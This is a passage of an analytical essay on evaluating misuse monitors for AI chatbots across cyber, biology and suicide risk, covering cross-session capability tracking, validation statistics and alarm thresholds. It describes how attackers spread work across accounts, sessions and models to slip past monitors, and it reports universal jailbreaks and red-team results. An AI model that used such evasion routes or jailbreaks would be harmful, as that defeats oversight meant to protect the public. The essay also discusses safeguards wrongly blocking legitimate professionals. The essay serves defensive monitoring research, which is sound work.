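Isak and Dressman's method, Magnet, is a capability inventory. Experts first break each harm into the parts someone would need to cause it. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks each part as supplied or not. Magnet merges the marks from all the user's sessions, so a part counts as supplied if any session supplied it.

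Here is how that works for an invented harm with five parts:

| | Part A | Part B | Part C | Part D | Part E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The user's list | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second session adds nothing, because the user already had part A. The user has two of the five parts, and Magnet raises a flag when that share reaches a level the company chooses. The method ignores what users say about their purpose, so it tracks the help they have obtained rather than their intent.

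The list partly solves the vaccine researcher's problem, since eleven conversations about one part count only once. It doesn't help if her job requires three of the parts.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 scenarios. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number. They didn't publish false-alarm rates, but the last two columns follow from their figures if half of the scenarios were attacks. (They describe the set as balanced, and on that assumption all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of scenarios.)

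| Method | Sensitivity | F1 score | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 61.0% | 1.8% | 25 |
| Store of 20 messages | 72.0% | 81.8% | 4.2% | 17 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 84.0% | 3.6% | 21 |

Looking across sessions clearly helps. Magnet caught 126 of 168 attacks, while checking each session separately caught 75. But Magnet caught just five more attacks than the message store and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

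The store also handled repeated messages poorly. When Isak and Dressman filled users' histories with 25 copies of one session's messages, the store's sensitivity fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies crowded out everything else. Magnet's sensitivity fell from 73% to 66%. In theory, copies should not affect Magnet, so the model that marks the parts is presumably a bit inconsistent.

Magnet finds more of the attackers by combining sessions, but its flags are no stronger as evidence than those from the session-by-session check. Its likelihood ratio is 21, which is weaker evidence than three of the independent sessions in the first table. If one user in 100,000 were an attacker, about one in 5,000 of Magnet's flags would be correct.

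The F1 scores obscure this because they depend on the share of test cases that are attacks, which is why Pramod and colleagues refuse to use F1. If one scenario in 100 had been an attack instead of one in two, Magnet's F1 score would have dropped from 84% to 28%, and the score for checking sessions separately would have dropped to about the same level. Magnet's big lead would have vanished without any change to the monitors.

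Even the 3.6% false alarm rate may be an underestimate for the people who matter most here, professionals who need several parts for their work. Isak and Dressman didn't test this group separately. The harmless scenarios mixed real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection with failed attempts at the attacks. With only six false alarms, the true rate in similar scenarios could also be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

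Isak and Dressman acknowledge other limits. They tested two harms, phishing and an incendiary weapon, neither of them biological. All of a user's activity came from one user ID, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the monitor. Magnet can also find only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts. This seriously limits it in biology, where companies worry about experts making something new.

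If the list only grows, harmless users also become more likely to be flagged over time. Suppose Magnet flags anyone with at least three of the five parts, and each harmless session has a 0.1% chance of adding each part, through honest work or a marking error. If these chances are independent, 0.7% of harmless users will have at least three parts after 100 sessions, 11% after 300, and 74% after 1,000. A monitor that flags few harmless users with short histories could end up flagging most of a company's longest-standing customers.

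### How fast should old evidence fade?

The obvious remedy is to give older evidence less weight, for example by halving each conversation's log likelihood ratio every 30 days. Eleven suspicious conversations in one week would still count almost in full. But a user with one such conversation a month could never accumulate more than twice the weight of a single conversation (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If each conversation has a likelihood ratio of 3, that is a combined ratio of 9. This method therefore protects harmless users with long histories, but it also makes attackers who spread their work over many months harder to detect.

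For suicide, it makes sense for evidence to fade fairly quickly. The man with the guitar may be fine by June, and he shouldn't get a crisis line number with every request for the rest of the year. A past attempt should count for longer, because it is a risk factor rather than a warning sign.

Someone who learned in January how to grow a virus still knows it in December, whereas a suicidal crisis may have passed by then. Magnet reflects this by never removing a part from the list. In cyber, some parts expire. A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, and a list of unpatched machines goes out of date when someone installs the patches. A cyber inventory could reasonably give each part its own expiry date.

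A user may lose the intent to do harm but still remember what he learned. For example, someone who was furious with his employer in March may have a new job by September. If a company records intent separately from the help a user received, it can give an old threat less weight over time without discounting the help.

Time without an attack is also evidence. Suppose half the people who have both the means and the intention to attack would act within any given year. Then each year without an attack halves the odds that a user is one of them, and five such years cut the odds by a factor of 32. This only works if the company would hear about an attack, which is more likely for a shooting than for a quiet theft of data.

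Knowledge lasts, but a monitor shouldn't treat uncertain evidence of it as permanent. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous examples stayed too long in their monitor's memory and caused many false alarms, so they removed duplicates and passed only the most suspicious examples to the model that makes the decision. Similarly, if a marker was only 60% sure that a session supplied part C, the list should record 60% rather than a permanent 1.

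Privacy rules may limit how far back a monitor can look. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include classifier outputs as well as the customer's text, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect others from harm. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days' data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

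Thirty days of logs is enough to capture a fast computer break-in. But if someone obtains one part of a biological project every six weeks, a 30-day window will never contain more than one part. The exception for preventing harm may not help, because the company has no reason yet to keep that user's logs longer.

A company could delete the text after 30 days and keep only the list of ones and zeros. That would be much less intrusive, but nobody could later check whether the five digits were right, even if a user appealed. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI designed for business customers, partly solves this problem because the customer keeps control of the text and can choose to share it when contesting an alert.

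### Whose conversations belong together?

All these methods require knowing which sessions to combine. For suicide, grouping sessions by account is usually good enough, since few people in a crisis would open a second account to avoid a helpline number. Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to open one, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account.

Isak and Dressman suggest looking at identifiers that are harder to change from one account to another, such as payment methods and devices. Each can also link unrelated people.

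| What the company tracks | What it can connect | Whom it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One user's separate conversations | People who share an account, or an owner and a thief |
| Device | Several accounts on one computer | Families and library users |
| Payment method | Several accounts with one payer | Employees with a company card |
| Organisation | Colleagues who work together | Everyone else who works there |

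If a list of evidence only grows, treating several people as one can make false alarms much more likely. Suppose ten colleagues have 100 sessions each, with the same chances as before. Tracking them separately gives each a 0.7% chance of a false alarm. Tracking them as one organisation combines their 1,000 sessions and raises the chance to 74%. A university tracked this way could set off a false alarm in the first week of term.

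The monitor in the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues groups similar requests from different accounts without using identifiers, and adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group. If the total is high enough, a language model reads the requests together. This noticeably slows only about 1% of traffic.

In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of cyber attacks that had been split across accounts, with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. Both did better when the ratio was ten to one. The monitor's advantage over the standard one shrinks as the share of harmless traffic grows, and a real service may have many thousands of harmless conversations for every harmful one. The simulated harmless traffic also consisted of ordinary programming and web tasks, which are easier to tell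 apart from an attack than a security professional's work is.

Similar requests can have an innocent explanation too. If 200 students on a security course start the same homework on Sunday evening, their requests will look a lot like those of one attacker using 200 accounts.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes a sensible rule for a related problem. Its system first looks for abnormal overall activity, without seeing which accounts took part. If it finds some, it then checks whether the same accounts keep turning up when the abnormal activity happens. Accounts don't count as suspicious just because they repeatedly appear together. For the students, this would mean finding evidence of an intrusion before treating their shared homework as a sign of conspiracy.

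## What can validate a monitor when confirmed cases are few?

A monitor that combines evidence sensibly can still fail on real users, so a company has to test it. The tests need to show that it catches true cases, that it doesn't flag professionals whose honest work looks risky, and that both results hold over time and on other products. Suicide researchers learned that their algorithms were weak by checking them against death registers. A company could do something similar for cyber with a lot of effort. In biology there are almost no confirmed cases to check against, so nobody could prove that a monitor worked, even if it was excellent.

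### What five cases can show

Suppose a company had five confirmed biological attackers among its past users, and its monitor caught all five. The measured sensitivity would be 100%, but a monitor that catches only 48% of attackers would also catch all five about one time in 40. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the result, therefore runs from 48% to 100%.

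When a monitor catches all *n* of its test cases, the lower end of this interval is 0.025 to the power 1/*n* (the exact two-sided method):

| Cases, all caught | Lower end of the interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 36 | 90% |
| 72 | 95% |

Missing one case out of five would lower the figure from 48% to 28%.

The first row has a real example. OpenAI wrote in September that, based on retrospective testing, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The result is somewhat reassuring, but one success out of one is compatible with almost any success rate, and OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran the test.

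The table is also valid only if the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Five accounts run by one gang, for example, provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one case than five.

### Thirty million harmless accounts

A similar rule applies to false alarms. If a monitor flags a share *p* of harmless accounts, the chance that it flags none of *n* such accounts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So a company that tests *n* harmless accounts without a false alarm can be fairly confident that *p* is below 3/*n*, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

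The earlier biology example assumed one true case in 10 million users. A monitor that caught 90% of true cases would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10 million for half of its flags to be right. To show a rate below that, a company would have to test about 30 million harmless accounts without a false alarm.

OpenAI could easily find 30 million accounts, which is 2.5% of its weekly users, but it would struggle to know that they are all harmless. At the assumed base rate, 30 million randomly chosen users would include about three true cases. A monitor that flagged nobody would pass the false-alarm test, but it would probably have missed all three. If a monitor flagged four people, someone would have to work out which of them, if any, were planning an attack.

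For cyber, at the assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000, about 300,000 harmless accounts would be enough to support the equivalent claim.

Neither overall number rules out a high false-alarm rate among virologists, so the company needs a separate test on people who do this kind of work. If it tested 3,000 of them and got no false alarms, it could claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 for that group. This is a much weaker claim than 1 in 10 million, but it is more relevant to the people most likely to lose access by mistake.

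### Accounts the company has already caught

Since confirmed attackers are scarce, companies test monitors on substitutes. The most obvious are accounts they have already banned, which are real, often include long histories and require no extra collection. But these include only the accounts that earlier monitors, reviewers or investigators noticed.

Suppose 1,000 attackers used a model and the old monitor caught 400. The company tests a new monitor on those 400 and it catches 380, or 95%. A copy of the old monitor would score 100% on the same test. The new monitor would catch only 60 of the 600 attackers the old one missed, so its real sensitivity is 44%, but the company can't learn this from the test.

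Cases that investigators found are better for validating a monitor if something other than that monitor prompted the investigation, such as a victim's complaint. Brown and colleagues describe an attack that Anthropic identified by piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions. Such cases are especially useful for testing cross-session monitoring because a monitor that reads one session at a time can miss them.

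Cases from another company would also help, because its monitors and investigators make different mistakes. For example, OpenAI could test its monitor on the ChatGPT accounts of attackers whom Anthropic had caught. Some of these would be people OpenAI's own systems had never noticed.

These cases would have their own bias. Companies would probably share the clearest and most serious ones, after their lawyers removed any details that identified innocent people. A monitor might need those details. Attackers also divide work between models, as the chikungunya platform did when it sent a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. A case that looks damning at one company could therefore consist of a few ordinary questions at another. And if several companies contribute accounts belonging to the same group, the collection will seem to contain more separate cases than it does.

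### People paid to attack

A company can hire red-teamers to supply as many known attackers as it will pay for, and they can look for weaknesses that past attackers never found. Red-teamers are good at showing that a weakness exists, but much worse at showing how often real attackers would get through, because they aren't a sample of real attackers.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 shows how much the result depends on the team and the stage of testing. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak succeeded on 83% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking turned off and on 10% in an early test with safeguards. The figure fell to 0% after OpenAI added more protections. This fix is useful, but it applies to one attack that the developers had already studied.

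The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber, which are tricks that work across many requests, in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6. Its testers often developed them within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. Astra may well be much harder to break, but the result also depends on how long the firms searched and what they tried.

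Tests with red-teamers can understate or overstate how well safeguards would work against real attackers. OpenAI told its testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, information no criminal would get, so their success rate could be too high. But a tester trying to extract forbidden answers over a few days may also be much easier to detect than a patient spy. To test cross-session monitoring, red-teamers would need ordinary accounts, several months and a reason to use the model for other things.

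### Invented conversations and trusted people

Synthetic conversations cost even less to produce, and developers know the right label for each because they wrote the scenario. They are biased because they contain only misuse that somebody thought of, usually with neater stories and less irrelevant material than real histories. Isak and Dressman relied on generated attacks for Magnet, which is one reason its results may not carry over to real users.

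Developers can reduce the problem by starting from real conversations. To test a separate system that reviews its agents' actions, OpenAI took real employee sessions and had Astra edit them so that an action became forbidden, for instance by removing the user's permission from a message. The same method would suit cyber, where permission often separates a penetration tester from a criminal. A company could remove the evidence of a client's permission from a real session and leave the rest unchanged. The test would still rely on an editor's idea of a criminal, but that criminal would behave much more like a working professional.

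To test a monitor for false alarms, a company needs users it can be confident are harmless. People in trusted access programmes are the natural choice, because their identities have been checked and they do the work a monitor is most likely to flag by mistake. But independent researchers, students and people in poorer countries are less likely to have been vetted. Vetted users also get more help than others and know the company is watching them, so their conversations may differ from those of unvetted colleagues.

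A partial solution is to test the monitor on conversations that vetted users had under standard access, before they were vetted. The company should also allow for mistakes in assuming these users are harmless, since a thief can take over a vetted account and an employee can turn malicious.

Users could supply some labels. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may ask the user to review an action that Astra's safeguards have flagged. The user's answers could help identify actions they never wanted, but are of little use for finding malicious users, who will say that the flagged action is fine.

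### How OpenAI tests its misuse monitor

OpenAI combines several of these substitutes. It tests its conversation monitor on borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real use, conversations that its investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen in real use. Biology and cybersecurity specialists and OpenAI employees checked the examples. OpenAI describes the test the same way for GPT-5.6 and Astra.

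For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported these sensitivities:

| What the monitor judged | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| The model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor therefore missed about one in 20 biology cases and one in five cyber cases. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so the monitor may do better on typical misuse.

The overall figure is higher than the other two, presumably because a case counts as caught if the monitor flags either the request or the answer. If so, the figures show how often the two checks miss the same cases. In cyber, the check on requests missed 25.1% of cases and the check on answers missed 20.2%. If the checks were independent, together they would have missed about 5%, but they missed 19.4%, barely fewer than the check on answers alone. In biology, independent checks would have missed 1.3%, but these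 missed 5.2%. Screening in stages has the same weakness.

OpenAI did not report a false-alarm rate or the number of examples with these figures. Without the number of examples, nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval. An overall sensitivity of 80.6% could come from 25 out of 31 cases, with an interval from about 63% to 93%, or from thousands of cases, with a much narrower interval.

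The mix of sources is sensible because each fills some of the others' gaps. But it leaves out real attackers whom OpenAI's monitors and investigators missed and whose methods nobody thought to simulate. Finding them requires reviewing traffic that the system has passed as harmless.

OpenAI seems to do something like this for a different danger, misbehaviour by its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways OpenAI evaluates its monitor for such misbehaviour, alongside recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. OpenAI's description of how it tested the misuse monitor includes no such audit.

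Even with better data, missed cases are hard to count. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI admits it can't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor of coding agents misses in open-ended real use. Monitoring agents is easier than monitoring users in one respect, because OpenAI can inspect an agent's reasoning but not a user's.

### A million labels and no people

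The Iris Cyber Probe, a small classifier from the AI company Reflection AI, came with a much larger test set. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it to read the internal activity of Reflection's Beam model as the model processes each word or part of a word (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The probe produces a running score for how harmful the request or the model's help is.

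The data came from about 52,000 conversations drawn from real use, automated red-teaming and outside suppliers. A language model divided these into just over a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. Labelling by chunk lets the probe learn to distinguish a harmful request from the model's polite refusal in the same conversation.

The researchers set the alarm so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations they had kept for calibration. They then left it there for every other test:

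| Test | Harmful material caught | Harmless material flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations from the same sources | 93.1% of chunks | 5.44% of conversations |
| Ordinary coding sessions | Not tested | 0.56% of sessions |
| Single cybersecurity requests | 78.7% of requests | 5.73% of requests |

The probe did very well on the first test, where Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks. But the probe flagged harmless cybersecurity requests about ten times as often as whole sessions of ordinary programming. A company that quoted only the 0.56% would describe how the probe treats programmers in general, but the people most worried about false alarms are closer to the bottom row.

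Alfano and colleagues also found conversations from real use harder to judge than their synthetic ones at the same alarm setting. In another test, they replayed recorded attacks that had already got past Beam's other defences. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, it still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, and the attacking software had no chance to adapt to the probe.

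The labels make the test easier than real use would be. The labelling model worked through a set of policy questions and labelled a chunk only if every plausible path through them led to the same answer. The score therefore excludes ambiguous chunks, which a deployed monitor would have to handle. The same process labelled the training and test data, so the 93.1% score measures how well the probe agrees with that process. Its agreement with a panel of security experts may differ.

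The million labels also aren't a million independent cases. The test set had about 25,000 harmful chunks in 2,828 conversations, or roughly nine in each. If the probe's misses were scattered at random, its 93.1% sensitivity for chunks would mean that an attacker with nine harmful chunks almost never escaped. But the probe could have the same sensitivity if its misses were concentrated in the conversations of a few careful people, who might then escape completely.

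False alarms accumulate across conversations. If the probe wrongly flagged 5.44% of a security professional's conversations, and the errors were independent, someone with 50 conversations would have a 94% chance of at least one false flag. At the false-alarm rate for ordinary coding sessions, the chance would be 24%.

Alfano and colleagues also trained versions of the probe with one label per conversation. These were worse at locating the harm but better at recognising which conversations contained any. A monitor of people might need labels for whole accounts, which are much harder to get than labels for chunks. The study provides good evidence that a company can detect harmful cyber content cheaply and quickly, but it doesn't show how many attackers such a probe would catch or how many defenders it would wrongly rate as dangerous.

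### A study that a company could run for cyber

A company could learn much more by testing a monitor on its own future traffic. Before seeing any results, it would fix the software, the alarm setting, the definition of a true case and the follow-up period for each account (say, six months). Otherwise, the developers could keep adjusting these after disappointing results until the monitor looked good.

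The monitor would then score accounts, but its scores would not restrict anybody or reach the staff who decide on bans. The company's existing safeguards would continue, because letting known attackers carry on for the sake of a study would be indefensible. For the same reason, reviewers in the study would have to report any attack in progress they found. The frozen scores would still show whether the monitor had rated the attacker's account as high-risk beforehand.

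Next, reviewers would examine a mix of accounts the monitor had flagged and a random sample of unflagged ones, without knowing which were which, because a reviewer who knows that an account was flagged will probably find something suspicious in it.

When attackers are rare, the accounts a monitor doesn't flag are the hardest to check. Suppose the study covers 10 million accounts that do security-related work, and 1,000 of them belong to attackers. The monitor flags 10,000 accounts, including 600 of the attackers'. Spending ten minutes on each flagged account would take one reviewer about a year.

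The other 400 attackers are among nearly 10 million unflagged accounts. A random sample of 10,000 of these accounts would most likely contain no attackers. By the rule of three, finding none would show only that the monitor had probably missed fewer than 3,000, so its sensitivity could be as low as 17%. A sample of 100,000 would contain about four attackers, which would narrow the plausible range for sensitivity to between 37% and 85%. Reviewing that sample would take one person roughly ten years, but a company with more than a billion users could afford to pay for the work.

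The reviewers could do better by sampling more accounts from just below the alarm threshold, where missed attackers are more likely, and giving each of those accounts less weight in the total. They should still sample some of the lowest-scoring accounts, because an especially careful attacker may score very low.

Reviewers can miss attackers too, so the final step would be to match accounts against confirmed incidents. When a company or hospital discovers an intrusion, investigators sometimes recover the attacker's code or learn which AI account the attacker used. If they linked 60 intrusions to accounts in the study, and the monitor had flagged 36 of those accounts before any data left the victim's network, its sensitivity for attackers identified this way would be 60%, with a confidence interval from about 47% to 72%.

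This is the best evidence in the study because someone outside the company discovered the harm. However, it over-represents attacks that are noticed quickly. A gang that locks a hospital's files and demands money will appear in the results within days, while a spy who quietly copies emails may not appear for years. The attackers in this group also got past the company's existing safeguards, so they are probably harder to catch than average. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how many attackers the new monitor would catch overall, but a good guide to how much it would add to those safeguards.

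Matching also requires the company to keep some data for longer than 30 days, OpenAI's default retention period for abuse-monitoring logs. It could keep only each account's score and the date of any flag.

### Will the result last?

A six-month study would end after the model it began with had been superseded. OpenAI released Astra's successor after eleven weeks, and SecureBio first got access to that successor 22 days before its public release. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model, so a result for one model's classifier doesn't automatically apply to the next. A monitor that reads only text could be reused more easily with a new model, but people will use a stronger model for different things.

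A company can't repeat the whole study for each release, but it could keep a locked set of reviewed accounts, run every new version of the monitor on them before launch and investigate any large change in the results. It would need to add recent cases regularly, or the set would gradually become a test of how people misused old models. A locked set could help the company notice changes early, such as the weaker jailbreak resistance Mowshowitz described in OpenAI's November models.

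A monitor needs to be checked again when it moves to another product. When OpenAI launched dots, agents that work continuously on a user's behalf, it ran Astra in dots and in Codex and compared how often the safeguards blocked the same kinds of cyber work. They blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming in both products. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex.

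That is reassuring about moving one model between two products from the same company, but monitors can do much worse on a different kind of attack. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, monitors that judged content rather than actions did barely better than chance when the malicious instruction came through a tool instead of from the user.

### What biology can't supply

A company could freeze a biology monitor and run it silently in the same way, and it could hire enough reviewers. But if one account in 10 million belonged to an attacker, the reviewers would have to examine about 10 million random accounts to expect to come across one, and they might not recognise the attacker. Experts who had read Anthropic's description of its biological cases disagreed about whether the cases involved weapons work, so reviewers would end up marking many flagged accounts "unknown".

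Matching against incidents is impossible for now, because there are no known biological attacks to match.

The company could still test the narrower claim that the monitor detects when an account has collected a defined set of restricted help over several conversations. Specialists would decide what belongs in the set and design projects around harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. Red-teamers would then work on these projects for months from ordinary accounts, mixing their requests with questions about legitimate work.

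OpenAI has made a start on this with GPT-5.6. Red-teamers attempted six new tasks based on scenarios involving novel biological threats, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. A test of cross-session monitoring should count projects caught instead of prompts, because someone who gets 19 routine answers and one blocked request may still have most of what they wanted.

If the monitor caught 95 of 100 such projects, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 89% to 98%. The projects would have to be more than variations on the same idea. The company could then run the monitor on the earlier conversations of 3,000 vetted biologists and report how many it flagged.

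Good results would be evidence that the monitor recognises this kind of help and rarely flags this kind of scientist. We could not infer from them what share of bioterrorists it would catch, and they would be least informative about an expert trying to make something new.

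## What does each error cost, and where should the alarm be set?

Even a well-tested monitor can only estimate the probability that a user is a true case. The company still has to decide how high that probability must be for each response, from a kinder answer to a ban.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the user is a true case, *B* the benefit of acting on a true case, and *C* the cost of acting on a harmless one. Acting is worthwhile on average if

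p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If an unneeded response does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 99 units of good, the company should act whenever *p* is above 1%.

*B* is the difference acting makes, which can be far smaller than the harm the user intends. If a ban would only delay an attacker by a few hours, *B* is small even if the attack would be terrible.

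Medical statisticians use the same reasoning to judge diagnostic tests. Vickers and Elkin introduced their method, decision curve analysis, in 2006. It gives each test a net benefit:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × C/B

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain this with prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In their invented example, 10% of men have a dangerous cancer, and a test catches 40% of those cancers with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.03, which is equivalent to finding three dangerous cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

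A chatbot monitor has a positive net benefit only if the ratio of *B* to *C* is greater than the number of false alarms for each true case flagged. The monitor in the earlier example caught 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users. At the three base rates used there, *B* would have to be at least 7 times *C* for suicidal planning, 1,100 times for cyber and 111,000 times for biology.

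The formula also works only if *p* matches the true risk. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten leaves its AUC unchanged, but a patient whose true risk is 40% would then hear that it is 4% and might skip the biopsy. A company could check a cyber monitor's probabilities against confirmed intrusions, but it has almost nothing to check a biology monitor's against, so the true risk behind a score of 1% might be one in a hundred or one in a million.

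### Why a phone call can tolerate so many false alarms

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) calculated how accurate a prediction must be to be worth paying for. The study simulated American adults with a primary care doctor, divided them into 1,000 levels of suicide risk, and followed them year by year until death. Everyone the simulated algorithm flagged was due a $76 assessment and the offer of one of two treatments. A programme counted as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health.

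| | Safety plan and follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly health care cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed, at a 5% false-alarm rate | 17% | 36% |
| Share of flagged patients who must be heading for an attempt within a year | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Share who must be heading for death by suicide within a year | 0.07% | 0.2% |

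The calls are therefore worth making even if more than 99 of every 100 people who get them would never have attempted suicide. At that minimum accuracy, a health system would have to treat roughly 750 people to prevent one attempt, and 8,500 to prevent one death. At $172 per person, that is about $1.5 million per death prevented, before counting any savings. Doctors already accept similar odds when they treat patients to prevent strokes. Ross and colleagues note that US guidelines recommend blood thinners for patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly stroke risk passes a threshold between 0.6% and 2%.

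The threshold is low because the calls are cheap and effective. If they prevented half as many attempts, the share of flags that would have to be right would double to 1.6%. That matters because most of the evidence on both treatments comes from people who had gone to an emergency department for help, often after an attempt. A patient who gets an unexpected call because of an algorithm may respond differently. Ross and colleagues also had no primary care data on harms such as stigma, so their model leaves those harms out. They thought the results justified pilot studies but not a large rollout.

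A more careful answer from ChatGPT costs far less than $172, so the threshold for giving one could be even lower. Nobody has measured how much a more careful answer helps, but *C* is so close to zero that even a small benefit would justify it.

When help is this easy to give, sorting people by risk may not be worthwhile. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) argues that mental health services should stop trying to pick out high-risk patients and try to give everyone an adequate standard of care. A chatbot could do the same by responding gently to every question about lethal doses, whatever the user said last week. The case for a safety summary is strongest when the later request, like the man's list of who should get his guitar, would look harmless by itself.

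### Some false alarms in mental health do serious harm

In mental health, a mistake generally matters little if it only shows someone a helpline number, but it matters a lot if it sends police to their door or puts them in a locked ward.

Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites an estimate of 1.2 million involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations a year in the United States. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studies what happens to people after these hospitalisations, using records from the county that includes Pittsburgh. Comparing patients who were hospitalised with those who weren't would be misleading, because the first group was in worse trouble to begin with. But chance largely determines which doctor assesses a patient, and some doctors commit people more readily than others. This let the researchers isolate the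 effect of hospitalisation on "judgment call" patients, whom one doctor would commit and another would send home.

Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* reports that hospitalisation made these patients significantly more likely to die by suicide or overdose in the following months, and also more likely to face criminal charges. But in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer calls the underlying analysis irresponsible and wants it retracted.

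If Emanuel and colleagues are right, *B* is negative for many people near the threshold, so for them no probability is high enough to justify acting. The result doesn't cover patients whom almost any doctor would commit. But a reviewer at an AI company has read only some messages, so their referrals to the police are likely to include many judgement calls.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids most of this danger. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them, so the user can get in touch first. The user can also remove the contact at any time.

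### Six responses to a suspicious account

For biology and cyber, possible responses range from giving a slightly vaguer answer to calling the police. The examples in this table are invented, but most of the harms in them have happened to real people.

| Response | Cost if the user is harmless | Cost of failing to do it to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A more careful answer | A student gets less detail and has to find a textbook | The attacker gets one more useful answer |
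| A narrower refusal boundary | A network defender loses help with a whole type of work, perhaps during an attack | The attacker keeps collecting help that the normal rules allow |
| A request for verification | A defender hands over a passport and waits for days; a student may have no institution to vouch for her | The attacker stays anonymous |
| Human review | A stranger reads a vaccine laboratory's unpublished results | Nobody spots a pattern that the software can't interpret |
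| A ban | A vaccine laboratory loses a tool in the middle of a project | The attacker keeps a working account |
| A report to the authorities | A student faces an investigation, which could damage her career or her visa even if it finds nothing | An attack that the police could have stopped goes ahead |

Each response needs its own threshold, which the company should set by comparing that response with the next milder one instead of with doing nothing. Suppose an unneeded careful answer does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful ban does 1,000. Against a real attacker, a careful answer does 600 units of good and a ban does 1,000. The company should then give careful answers to anyone whose probability of being an attacker is above about 0.2%. The threshold for a ban is about 71%, because moving from careful answers to a ban does only 400 more units of good if the user is an attacker and 999 more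 units of harm if not. Comparing the ban with doing nothing would put its threshold at 50%.

Unlike the other four, verification and human review mainly serve to improve the estimate of *p*. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for verification on the grounds that a system that identifies its users can treat identical requests differently. If checking an account's owner lowers the probability from 1% to almost nothing, the company can give the honest user her tools back and look at somebody else. The title overstates what access controls can do, though, because the chikungunya researchers seem to have had a real institute behind them, and many honest students don't.

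Reporting someone to the police can be reasonable at a much lower probability than banning them if a life may be at stake and the police can rule the person out quickly and discreetly. *C* is far higher if officers are likely to arrive with guns drawn.

### Legitimate work that safeguards blocked in 2026

There is already evidence of the harms in the middle of the table, but most of it concerns filters that look at one request or task at a time. Ratings based on many conversations could reduce or increase these harms.

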